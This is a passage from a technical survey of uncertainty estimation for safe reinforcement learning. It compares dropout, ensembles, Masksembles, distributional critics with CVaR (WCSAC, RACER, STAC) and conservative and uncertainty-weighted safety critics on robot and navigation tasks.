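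Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the procedure a theoretical basis. When a posterior is too hard to compute, variational inference approximates it with the distribution from a simpler family that has the smallest KL divergence from it. They interpret dropout as defining such a family over the network's weights, in which each unit's weights are either at their learned values or at zero. Ordinary training with dropout then approximately finds the best member of the family, and each random pass through the network draws one sample from it. On this view, many existing networks already contained an unused approximate posterior.

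Osband and colleagues object that this distribution does not narrow as data accumulate. A single linear unit is enough to see why. It has input x and weight w, dropout keeps it with probability p, and when it is kept its output is scaled up by 1/p so that the average remains wx. The variance of the output is

w²x² (1 − p)/p

This expression does not include the sample size. With p = 0.9, the standard deviation is always one third of the prediction. If the unit predicts a 2% risk of slipping on the wet floor, the standard deviation is 0.67 percentage points whether the robot has crossed 100 times or 10,000 times. The correct standard error after 10,000 crossings is 0.14 percentage points. The robot has passed the stairwell only three times, without falling, so the best-fitting prediction is zero and its standard deviation is also zero, even though the robot knows far less about the stairwell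 than about the wet floor.

The weight w does depend on the data, so one might hope that training would adjust it to the amount of evidence. For one observation y, the expected squared error under dropout is

(y − wx)² + w²x² (1 − p)/p

Training minimises the average of this over the data. Copying every observation ten times doesn't change the average, so the best w stays the same. Osband and colleagues prove that, for any architecture and loss, copying the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the case somewhat contrived, since real agents rarely see exact copies, but an agent needs to distinguish one safe pass from a thousand identical ones to tell when it has seen enough.

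The usual reply is that the dropout rate p can be learned too. Concrete dropout replaces the on-off switch with a smooth approximation, so that gradients can adjust p along with the weights. One term in the objective penalises noise and grows with each observation, while another rewards noise and stays fixed, so more data leads to less noise. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that it does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

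The linear unit's uncertainty shrinks too fast. If the unit has its own dropout rate, the best rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of observations n, while a true posterior variance falls in proportion to 1/n. After 1,000 crossings of the wet floor, the unit's standard deviation would be about 0.01 percentage points, against a correct standard error of 0.44. In practice a whole layer usually shares one rate. This slows the fall, but it also makes the rate depend on the total amount of data, so thousands of crossings of the wet floor reduce the noise at the stairwell too.

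*Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* criticizes the theory itself, arguing that the variational objective is ill-defined because the dropout distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. Dropout either keeps or drops each unit, so it puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings. A posterior over continuous weights gives any finite set a probability of zero, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite. Monte Carlo dropout may still be a useful way to perturb a network, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments instead of the Bayesian derivation.

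Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty of its own. Let Y be the uncertain value of the next state, with variance σ²_Y, and let X be the critic's random prediction for the current state. If the algorithm draws X and Y independently, as it does when it uses fresh dropout masks for each, the expected squared error is

(mean of X − mean of Y)² + variance of X + σ²_Y

The error is smallest when the variance of X is zero, however large σ²_Y is. Osband and colleagues use this to show that training removes uncertainty from the earlier state even if the later state has exactly the right amount. Dropout's fixed rate prevents the variance from reaching zero, but the remaining variance is noise from the masks and is unrelated to σ²_Y. An ensemble with independent targets avoids this problem because each critic's prediction and target belong to the same network and vary together.

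### Two early tests on robots

The first safety applications combined bootstrapping and dropout. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, reasoned that a robot must have some collisions to learn to avoid them, and that slow collisions do little damage. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts whether the robot will hit something within the next few steps. It is a collision model rather than a critic, but they used its uncertainty in the same way. They chose bootstrapping because it responds to unfamiliar inputs, and added dropout because a small robot can run only a few networks in real time. They acknowledged that dropout alone underestimates uncertainty.

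The pessimistic probability of a collision is

L( mean of f + k · standard deviation of f )

where f is the network's output before the last step, in which the function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The order matters. If f has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, the ordinary prediction is L(−4), or about 2%, and with k = 2 the pessimistic one is L(0), or 50%. Near 0 or 1 the squeezing flattens differences, so a spread calculated afterwards would be misleadingly small. A planner then multiplies the pessimistic probability by the square of the speed and adds the result to the cost of the plan. Where the networks disagree, the cheapest plan is to go slowly, and the robot speeds up as they come to agree.

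In simulation, a small drone had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a single cylinder. With k = 0 it came close to the target speed but had fast collisions while learning. With k above zero the collisions were slower, and with a very large k the final flight was slower too. Kahn and colleagues then replaced the standard deviation with a constant to test whether the uncertainty estimate did more than slow the drone down everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance, while a constant of 100 made training safer but greatly reduced performance. None of these offered as good a compromise as the estimated standard deviation, so the estimate must have contained some information about where the danger was.

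The results on real machines are similar but less certain. In five runs per setting, a drone flying around one obstacle had substantially fewer collisions with the uncertainty term, especially at high speed, but made slower progress towards the target speed. In only two runs per setting, the cautious version of a model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, and both versions eventually completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. The ensemble on these machines had five networks, compared with 50 in the simulation.

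*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extended the approach to moving obstacles that represented pedestrians. It used five recurrent networks, which process a history of observations, and ran each 20 times with dropout. The 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds per step on a small two-processor machine. For each of 11 possible headings, a planner added three weighted terms: the average probability of collision, the variance of that probability and the time to the goal. Kahn and colleagues had slowed the robot in proportion to its uncertainty, but Lütjens and colleagues did not, because stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance on a motorway.

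They trained the robot in ordinary conditions and then tampered with its observations. The total variance rose from 0.36 to 0.82 with added sensor noise, to 1.37 with the obstacle's velocity hidden, to 1.93 with a fifth of the observations dropped and to 2.41 with the obstacle's position hidden. In three of these four conditions, the uncertainty-aware robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored the variance. With dropped observations it had about as many, despite the second-highest variance. A high variance indicates that the planner's predictions are unreliable, but the planner can do better only if one of the 11 headings is clearly safer.

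A fifth test was closer to the danger that motivated the study, a pedestrian who does not make way. The robot had trained only with obstacles that cooperated in avoiding collisions, and was now tested with some that did not. The variance did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the new obstacles may have resembled those in the training data, since a cooperative pedestrian at a distance also walks in a straight line. If the second explanation is right, a better ensemble would have the same problem, because the inputs would still resemble the training data even though their consequences had changed.

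Unlike Kahn's study, this one deliberately made the robot less cautious early in training. The weight on the variance was at first a large negative number, so the robot sought out uncertain actions. Later the weight became a penalty. This schedule led to a better policy than a constant penalty, with which 80% of runs still ended in a collision when an obstacle was directly in the robot's path. But it is acceptable only in a simulator, because the robot takes more risks while it learns.

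### Masksembles and the cost of independence

Ensembles and dropout can both be seen as collections of subnetworks. An ensemble has a few that share no weights, while dropout has a practically endless supply that share most of theirs. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, attribute dropout's poor uncertainty estimates to this sharing. Because the masks change at every step, each unit has to work with every other unit, and the subnetworks all learn to make similar predictions.

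Masksembles uses a small number of masks, N, which the designer draws once and never changes. During training each example passes through one of them, chosen at random. At prediction time the network runs once per mask, and the spread of the N outputs is the uncertainty. Each mask keeps M units, out of M × S units in total, and the scale S controls the overlap. On average two masks share M/S units, and the number in either mask is 2M − M/S, so the shared fraction is

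(M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1/(2S − 1)

With M = 100 and S = 2, the layer has 200 units, and two masks share about 50 of the 150 units they use between them, or one third. At S = 1 all masks are identical, so there is only one network. As S grows, the overlap shrinks towards zero and the subnetworks become a true ensemble. If N grows instead, training rarely uses the same mask twice, and the method becomes dropout that switches each unit off with probability 1 − 1/S.

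In image classification, Durasov and colleagues report uncertainty estimates about as good as an ensemble's, using a fraction of the computing resources. The designer trains and stores only one network, and a mask adds just a multiplication to each layer. Prediction still takes N passes, like an ensemble of N networks, and a larger S requires either a wider layer or smaller subnetworks.

The savings from sharing are considerable for critics too. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training speed on one graphics processor for separate networks and three cheaper substitutes. The first substitute has a common body and a separate output layer for each member. The second feeds several copies of the input through one network and reads off several outputs. The third gives every member the same weight matrices but scales their inputs and outputs differently. The speeds are relative to a single critic:

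| Type of ensemble | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Common body, separate output layers | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Several inputs and outputs in one network | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Common weights, separate scaling | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Training 64 separate critics takes only about nine times as long as training one, because the processor handles many small networks at once. Memory use grows 64-fold, which is tolerable for a robot's small critic but prohibitive for a large vision or language model. Few tasks need that many critics: going from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference on the walking tasks, though it raised scores on the large mazes from 46.8 to 72.6 and from 58.2 to 71.4.

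One version of Chenreddy and Delage's method avoids the ensemble. A single network predicts the average values, and a small component added to it uses learned weights and a fixed random prior to turn random numbers into variations around those averages. Because the variations are linear in the random numbers, the covariance for the ellipsoid can be calculated from a formula without sampling. In the landing task, a pass through the data took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for an ellipsoid calculated from separate critics, and the scores were about the same.

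The ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues tested with shared weights, which save computation, did less well. They were competitive on the walking tasks, but in the mazes they were very unreliable and failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. This is probably because shared layers give the members the same errors, which bootstrapping then spreads from state to state as if independent estimates had confirmed them. Masksembles, which was not in the comparison, also shares weights. Its success in classifying images, where each example has a correct label, is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a critic that learns from its own predictions.

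## Distributional critics and risk measures

Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble doesn't measure how much the cost varies from one episode to the next. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but in one episode out of ten the cost is four times the limit.

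A distributional critic predicts the probability distribution of the total cost that follows an action. The actor can then avoid an action whose worst outcomes are unacceptable, even if its average cost is acceptable.

### Three forms of distributional critic

The critic still learns from its own predictions, but its target is now a distribution. To compute this target, the algorithm takes the distribution predicted for the next state and action, multiplies every possible total by γ and adds the observed cost c. A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so the designer must choose a form for the distribution.

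A categorical critic has a fixed grid of totals and learns a probability for each. Suppose the grid has points at 0, 10, 20 and so on, the observed cost is 1 and γ is 0.99. A next-state total of 10 becomes 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, which is not on the grid. The algorithm moves 91% of the probability of 10.9 to 10 and 9% to 20, which preserves the average, and trains the network to match the resulting probabilities.

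A quantile critic has fixed probabilities and learns the total corresponding to each. Its 90% quantile should be a cost that nine outcomes in ten stay below. Quantile regression learns this value by penalizing errors unevenly. For the 90% quantile, an error counts nine times as much if the prediction is too low as if it is too high, so the two penalties balance when nine times as many outcomes fall below the prediction as above it. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the desired percentage as an extra input, so it can estimate any quantile.

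A Gaussian critic outputs only a mean and a variance. It is the simplest to implement, but it assumes that costs follow a bell curve.

### CVaR and the Gaussian formula

To make the actor cautious, the designer has to reduce the distribution to one number. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. Averaging a quantile critic's highest predicted costs gives a direct estimate of CVaR.

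For a Gaussian critic there is an exact formula, which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, used to build Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic:

CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] · √V

Q is the mean cost and V its variance. The function φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point that a fraction α of that distribution lies below. The factor in square brackets depends only on α: it is 0.20 for α = 0.9, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.755 for α = 0.1. If an action has a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, its worst tenth of outcomes averages

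5 + 1.755 × 4 ≈ 12.0

With a limit of 10, the action's average cost is acceptable, but its cost in the tail is too high. WCSAC replaces the mean cost with CVaR in both the actor's objective and the update of the Lagrange multiplier λ, so the penalty keeps rising until the estimated CVaR is within the limit.

The formula resembles the pessimistic estimate of Wu and colleagues, who add k standard deviations to the mean, but the standard deviation measures something else. Theirs is the disagreement among several critics about the average cost. In WCSAC, it is the variation in the cost itself. When the state and action determine the immediate cost, WCSAC's equation for the variance simplifies to

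V(s, a) = γ² Var[Q(s′, a′)] + γ² E[V(s′, a′)]

This equation has the same form as the uncertainty Bellman equation, but the variance on the right is taken over the next states and actions that may occur, not over plausible models of the environment. More data make the estimate of V more accurate but do not shrink it towards zero.

WCSAC is designed to keep the tail of the cost distribution within the limit in every state, which is stricter than limiting the tail over whole episodes. Suppose one episode in ten passes a hazard, and one in ten of those has a cost of 100. Over all episodes, 1% have a cost of 100, so the worst tenth averages 10. Once the robot has reached the hazard, 10% of the possible continuations have a cost of 100, so the worst tenth averages 100. If the limit is 25, the policy satisfies it at the start of the episode but exceeds it at the hazard.

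Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in a navigation task with one hazard and a cost limit of 15. The Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic met the limit with a mean cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8 and so accounted for nearly all the cost. Unconstrained soft actor-critic had a higher mean cost, 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged only 56.5. WCSAC with α = 0.1 reduced the average for the worst tenth to 14.3. Its reward was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for the Lagrangian version.

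### When costs are not bell-shaped

Tetteh and Fleming's example also shows how the Gaussian formula can fail. The costs of 0 and 100 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula puts the mean of the worst tenth at about 63, while the true mean is 100. Accidents often produce costs of this kind, with many harmless episodes and a few very bad ones.

In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), the same group compared the Gaussian critic with an IQN on a toy problem. A spy collects information on a series of missions and leaves traces, which count as the cost. In one version of the problem, spies who learn too little in their first five missions have to retire, so total costs form two clusters. With α = 0.1, the agent with the Gaussian critic exceeded the cost limit in this version, while the agent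 with the IQN stayed within it. Both agents stayed within the limit when every spy completed 100 missions and total costs were close to a bell curve.

The results were similar in two harder navigation tasks, each with a limit of 25. The agents had to keep the average cost of their worst half of episodes below it:

| Safety critic | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: worst-half cost | CarButton: reward | CarButton: worst-half cost |
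|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, costs ignored | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
| Gaussian | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| IQN | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

With the Gaussian critic, λ soon settled at a low value even though actual costs were above the limit. The critic had underestimated the tail of the cost distribution, so the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe and stopped improving it. The IQN critic avoided this error, but in CarButton the safe agent received almost no reward.

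### What one distributional critic misses

A single distributional critic represents aleatoric uncertainty. It has no separate measure of how much data its predictions rest on.

Suppose a slip on the wet floor costs 50. After 10,000 crossings, the critic has learned that 2% of them end in a slip. The mean cost is 1, but the worst tenth of crossings averages 10, so using CVaR makes the robot more cautious there. At the stairwell, all three passes cost zero, so the best-fitting distribution gives zero a probability of 100%, and its CVaR is zero at every level of α. Using CVaR therefore adds no caution at the stairwell, even though three passes are too few to estimate the risk.

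A real network generalises from other places, so its prediction at the stairwell may not be exactly zero. But the width of that prediction, like the spread of an ensemble, then depends on which familiar places look similar to the stairwell.

Setting α lower doesn't help if the predicted distribution leaves out the accident. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method models only the randomness of the environment and the policy, and that it cannot ensure safe training. They suggest using epistemic uncertainty in future work.

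### RACER: an ensemble of distributions

To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, one can train several distributional critics independently and combine their predictions. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) does this for a small off-road car that has to learn to drive fast without rolling over. It uses categorical critics, each trained on its own target. Because these critics predict reward, low values are bad, and CVaR is the average of the lowest tenth of the distribution.

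To combine the critics, RACER averages their predicted probabilities, which gives a mixture distribution, and then calculates the CVaR of that mixture. Stachowicz and Levine prove that

CVaR(mixture) ≤ average of the members' CVaRs

For costs, where high outcomes are bad, the inequality reverses. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 for certain, and another predicts a 20% chance of 0 and otherwise 10. Their CVaRs over the worst tenth of outcomes are 10 and 0, which average 5. The mixture of the two has a 10% chance of 0, so its CVaR is 0. The average is higher because it includes the worst tenth of each critic's outcomes, even for the critic that predicts no failures, while the mixture's worst tenth comes entirely from the critic that predicts them.

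The extra pessimism is smaller when fewer critics predict the danger. If only one critic out of five predicts the 20% chance of failure, the mixture has a 4% chance of 0 and its worst tenth averages 6, compared with 8 for the average of the members' CVaRs. Critics can also disagree without making the mixture any more pessimistic. Stachowicz and Levine give an example in which two critics predict averages of D/2 and −D/2 for the worst half of outcomes. Both the average of these two values and the mixture's CVaR are zero. They also prove that the extra pessimism cannot exceed the average distance between the members' tails and the mixture's tail. In simulations with random distributions, the extra pessimism closely followed that distance.

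RACER also adds a training term that makes the predicted distributions narrower for actions in the data and wider for actions beyond the car's current speed limit. The speed limit starts low, and the algorithm adjusts it to improve the CVaR, so it should rise only when the critics predict with high confidence that driving faster is safe. This requires starting with a set of actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly.

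On the real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice during training and ordinary soft actor-critic failed four times. Two of soft actor-critic's failures happened above 2 metres per second, while none of RACER's did. With so few failures, the difference in number could easily be due to chance. RACER's final lap time was also shorter, at 5.2 seconds compared with 5.9.

The simulations are better evidence. They count rollovers over 250,000 training steps, averaged over five runs:

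| Method | Rollovers, flat terrain | Rollovers, bumpy terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 363 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 445 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 | 165 |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 152 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 |

Removing the epistemic part increased rollovers by 77% on flat terrain and 65% on bumpy terrain. This is direct evidence that representing ignorance in the critic can reduce accidents during training, whereas most of the WCSAC results concern the finished policy. But the variant without the epistemic part lacks both the ensemble and the additional training term, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. That variant also had fewer than half as many rollovers as soft actor-critic, so much of RACER's improvement over soft actor-critic came from its other parts.

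WCSAC did poorly because training with its Gaussian critic was unstable. Its final speed on flat terrain was 2.3 metres per second (standard deviation 3.0 between runs), compared with 6.8 metres per second for RACER.

In one simulated rollover, only one member of the ensemble predicted the failure. The mean prediction remained high, but the CVaR of the mixture dropped sharply. A single critic could have failed to predict the rollover, and so could an ensemble in which no member had learned to predict it.

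### Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart

*BCPPO* (2026) points out that RACER exposes the actor jointly to random variation in returns and to disagreement among the critics. The actor receives one pessimistic number, which doesn't show whether more experience would reduce the pessimism.

In Li and colleagues' algorithm, each critic predicts a set of cost quantiles. For each quantile, the algorithm takes the mean across critics and subtracts β times their standard deviation. If two critics put the 95% quantile at 0 and 20, the mean and standard deviation are both 10, so β = 1 gives an adjusted quantile of 0. The algorithm then adds up the adjusted quantiles in the upper tail. The size of the tail determines how much randomness matters, and β separately determines how much disagreement between critics matters.

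This bound is optimistic because Li and colleagues use it to guide exploration. Adding the standard deviations instead of subtracting them would give a pessimistic bound of 20. To train the critics, Li and colleagues pool all the critics' quantiles and discard the lowest predicted costs, which counteracts off-policy methods' tendency to underestimate cost.

### The case for pessimism about randomness

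*Stochastic Actor-Critic* argues that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong basis for pessimism when the purpose is to correct overestimated rewards. Overestimating rewards is the counterpart of underestimating costs in off-policy safety methods. Many algorithms compensate for it by using the lowest prediction of two or more critics. But critics disagree most about unfamiliar actions, so this discourages the agent from trying the actions it should learn about.

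The proposed algorithm, STAC, has a single Gaussian critic that models the uncertainty in one step. Leaving out a term that keeps the actions varied, its target is

r + γ [ μ(s′, a′) − β σ(s′, a′) ]

where μ is the predicted mean and σ the predicted standard deviation. The target uses a single number for the value of the next state instead of its full distribution, so σ is meant to cover only the randomness of the next reward, state and action, and the variability caused by continual changes to the actor. Under an assumption that rules out heavy tails, the overestimation is at most proportional to the variance σ². The actor maximises the same pessimistic value, and because the algorithm subtracts βσ at every step, the caution accumulates along a path.

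In eight of nine simulated control tasks, with five runs each, STAC scored higher than a version that used the minimum of two critics. On a difficult walking course it scored 160 against 32. The comparison somewhat favors STAC, because its scores use the pessimism and dropout settings that worked best in each task. The best β varied widely between tasks. In one hopping task, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 1,132 to 3,364, while in a lunar landing task the same change lowered it from 266 to −78.

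Trying unfamiliar actions can help an agent find more reward, but a safe agent has reason to avoid them, because a robot at the stairwell may fall and be destroyed. STAC's σ is also not a reliable warning of this danger, for the same reason as in WCSAC. STAC's only safety-related test was a toy problem in which the agent could cross a danger zone or go around it. The agent went around more often with a larger β, but the random penalties in the zone were part of the environment, and the agent could learn them from data. The test used one run for each value of β.

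### How accurate the learned tails are

Even as a measure of randomness, the learned distribution may be wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a bound for the resulting error. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles, the error in CVaR is at most

δ / √α

In the worst case, the entire error lies in the part of the distribution that CVaR uses. With δ = 2, the estimate can be off by 2 for the mean, 6.3 for the worst tenth and 20 for the worst hundredth. Guarding against rarer accidents therefore requires a more accurate critic, even though there is less data on them.

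In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) measured the errors directly. He trained 33 agents with categorical, quantile or IQN critics on simplified versions of three Atari games. In selected states, he compared the predicted return distributions of the two best actions with 2,000 simulated continuations of each. He looked for risk trade-offs, where neither action is better at every quantile, because a cautious agent and one that maximizes the mean return can choose differently only in those cases.

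The simulations confirmed none of the strongest 2% of predicted trade-offs and refuted between 40% and 95% of them, depending on the game and the type of critic. In some states of Breakout, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the critic still predicted different risks for the two actions. The test could detect real trade-offs, since it confirmed 96% to 100% of them in a corridor where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a gamble with the same average.

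Prasad then checked whether CVaR picked the safer action in states where the critic predicted a strong trade-off and the simulations showed a clear difference. In Breakout, the quantile critic's CVaR was right 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher predicted mean. In Seaquest, CVaR was right only 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the mean. He found no way to tell from the critic alone whether CVaR or the mean would be more accurate.

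The false trade-offs differed between agents trained on the same game with different random seeds, and they did not disappear with more training. Prasad attributes them to the learning process, in which the critic's targets keep shifting as the policy changes. STAC deliberately counts this variability as part of σ because it contributes to overestimation. The same spread could therefore help correct a bias in the average and still be a poor guide to which action is more dangerous.

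An ensemble of five critics reduced the share of refuted trade-offs from 95% to 57% in the game Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. This result does not test RACER's method, because Prasad averaged the members' quantiles instead of their probabilities. The CVaR of averaged quantiles is the average of the members' CVaRs, so in the earlier example it would be 5 instead of 0. The games also had no separate safety cost, and the simulations measured real randomness, which an epistemic warning is not supposed to match.

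### Tail costs in safety tests

Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for policies trained with standard safe algorithms. In three navigation tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. They then tested whether a distributional critic could reduce it.

Their algorithm has three quantile cost critics and penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted outcomes. It also shifts actions during data collection towards higher reward and lower cost. In three of four locomotion tasks with a cost for moving too fast, the worst tenth of episodes stayed within the limit in every training run. In the fourth, one run in five narrowly exceeded it. But a variant that penalised only the mean cost was just as safe in the two tasks where they tried it, so the distributional objective was unnecessary for controlling the tail in those tasks.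 On the one-legged Hopper robot, that variant had a worst-tenth cost of 0.5 and a reward of 1,246, compared with 1.0 and 877 for the full method.

They also ran a Gaussian version of WCSAC with a fixed cost penalty. It was safe in every run for two of the four robots, but its reward on one of these, the four-legged Ant, was −683. On Hopper, the average cost over its worst 10% of episodes was 180.

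No method controlled the tail in the four navigation tasks with many hazards. The worst-tenth cost of Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm ranged from 204 to 468, and its mean reward never exceeded 5. In a separate experiment, they combined a quantile critic with a penalty that rose when recent episodes had high tail costs. As the penalty increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. The IQN agents of Yang and colleagues met their limit in similar tasks, but that limit applied to the worst half of episodes, and the agents also lost most of their reward.

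Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable only if a policy can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in the locomotion tasks. In one navigation task, where a robot had to press buttons among hazards, only 7% of episodes were safe, and only some of those earned a high reward. Because all the locomotion tasks had speed limits and all the navigation tasks had obstacles, the experiments cannot separate this explanation from other differences between the two groups. When Tetteh and Fleming left only one hazard in a navigation task, 90% of episodes were safe and the reward was high, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of 41.

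## Safety critics that need only one network

A single critic uses less memory and time than an ensemble, but it has no other networks whose disagreement could indicate uncertainty. Researchers have instead made single critics cautious by changing the training loss, measuring how easily the critic's parameters move, or adding outputs that describe its uncertainty.

### Pessimism built into the training loss

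Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. They started from conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates reward when an agent learns from recorded data, and reversed its sign. Training minimises

½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + w · ( E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)] )

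The squared error is the usual one for temporal-difference targets. The rest, with weight w, lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data and raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. If the network could set every prediction independently, the result would be

Q(s, a) = target + w · ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

where β(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. If an action makes up 10% of the data but the policy now chooses it 30% of the time, its predicted risk rises by 2w.

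This critic is pessimistic but doesn't measure uncertainty, because its formula contains only a ratio and not the amount of data behind it. Suppose the robot went past the stairwell on 3 of 30 approaches and crossed the wet floor on 10,000 of 100,000, and the policy would now do each 30% of the time. The critic adds 2w to both risks, although the robot has far more data about the wet floor.

The critic also filters actions. The agent draws an action from the policy and executes it only if its predicted risk is at most

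(1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate)

With a limit d of 3%, a recent failure rate of 1% and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.02%. If the recent rate is above the limit, the threshold is negative, so no probability can fall below it. After 100 unsuccessful draws, the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine this critic with a trust region and prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

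d + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ·m/(1−γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term comes from constrained policy optimization. With the settings Bharadhwaj and colleagues use, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this term is about 1,400m and the overestimate subtracts 100Δ, so Δ has to exceed 14m to offset it. When m is 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 is enough. In the worst case they consider, m = 2, Δ would have to exceed 28, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. The proof also assumes that every executed action passed the filter. They acknowledge that this is false early in training, when the agent often has to settle for the least bad of 100 actions.

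A second theorem bounds the total number of failures over a whole training run. If the designer tightens the limit in proportion to 1/√t, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training only doubles the bound.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and pushing a block without toppling it. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe methods and earned similar or higher rewards. One agent in the comparison used a safety critic that measured uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 networks. That agent also reached a failure rate near zero, but later, so measuring uncertainty explicitly gave no advantage in this comparison. Even with the limit set to zero, the conservative agent failed quite often at first because the new critic's predictions were still poor.

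### How pessimism flattens the cost map

A pessimistic critic can make the agent less safe. Adding the same amount to every predicted risk preserves the differences between actions only until a prediction reaches 100%, after which larger additions shrink them. Suppose a left turn has a 10% risk of failure and a right turn 50%, and the right turn earns 2 more reward. With a cost weight λ of 10, the penalty for the extra risk is 10 × 0.4 = 4, which exceeds the extra reward, so the update favours the left turn. A critic that adds 80 percentage points and stops at 100% predicts 90% and 100%. The penalty for the extra risk is then only 1, so the update favours the right turn. If the critic predicted 100% for both turns, no value of λ would make the update favour the left turn.

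Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, describe this as a general weakness of conservative critics. The predicted cost map becomes high and flat, so its gradient no longer points away from the hazards. In safe places, an inflated cost can cancel the reward gradient and stop the policy from improving.

They measured the effect in CarGoal2, a navigation task with 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the predicted cost gradient was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The conservative critic separated hazardous from safe areas better overall, with a contrast error of 0.04 compared with 0.09, but it got the slope between those areas wrong, and the actor follows that slope. Bharadhwaj and colleagues had themselves warned that with too much overestimation, no action would pass the filter.

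### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues' remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), applies the pessimism mainly where the critic's parameters are poorly determined. Let g be the gradient of the predicted cost Q(s, a) with respect to those parameters. For each sample in a training batch, the Gauss-Newton influence score is

u(s, a) = gᵀ ( Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + ρI )⁻¹ g

The sum runs over the batch, and ρ is a tiny number that makes the matrix invertible. The score is high if the prediction depends on parameters that few other samples help to determine.

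In a critic with a separate parameter for each place, the matrix counts visits. If 63 of a batch's 64 samples come from the corridor and one comes from the stairwell, u is 1/63 for the corridor and 1 for the stairwell. USC converts u into a weight, log(1 + u), and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The corridor gets a weight of 0.016, and the stairwell gets 0.69, or 1.39 if its predicted cost is above average.

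A real critic uses the same parameters for all places, but USC's networks have more than 65,000 of them, so they can usually change one prediction without changing the other 63 in the batch. An exact calculation would then give almost every sample a score near 1. Scores can differ usefully only if many gradients nearly coincide or if the program approximates the matrix. In Bethell and colleagues' test, the scores did differ, and the critic's error rose almost steadily with the score.

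The weight ũ multiplies a pessimism term in the critic's loss:

½ ũ(s, a) · [ z(s, a) − log Σ exp z(s, a′) ]

Here z is the predicted cost in standard deviations from the batch mean, and the sum covers randomly chosen actions a′. Minimising this term raises the predicted cost of the random actions relative to the recorded one. Most of the increase goes to actions whose predicted cost is already high. If two random actions have z = 0 and z = 3, the second receives 95% of the increase. This should make predicted cost rise more sharply at the edges of hazards instead of raising it everywhere. The published formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which would lower the predicted cost of random actions. This contradicts the paper's description, so it is probably a sign error.

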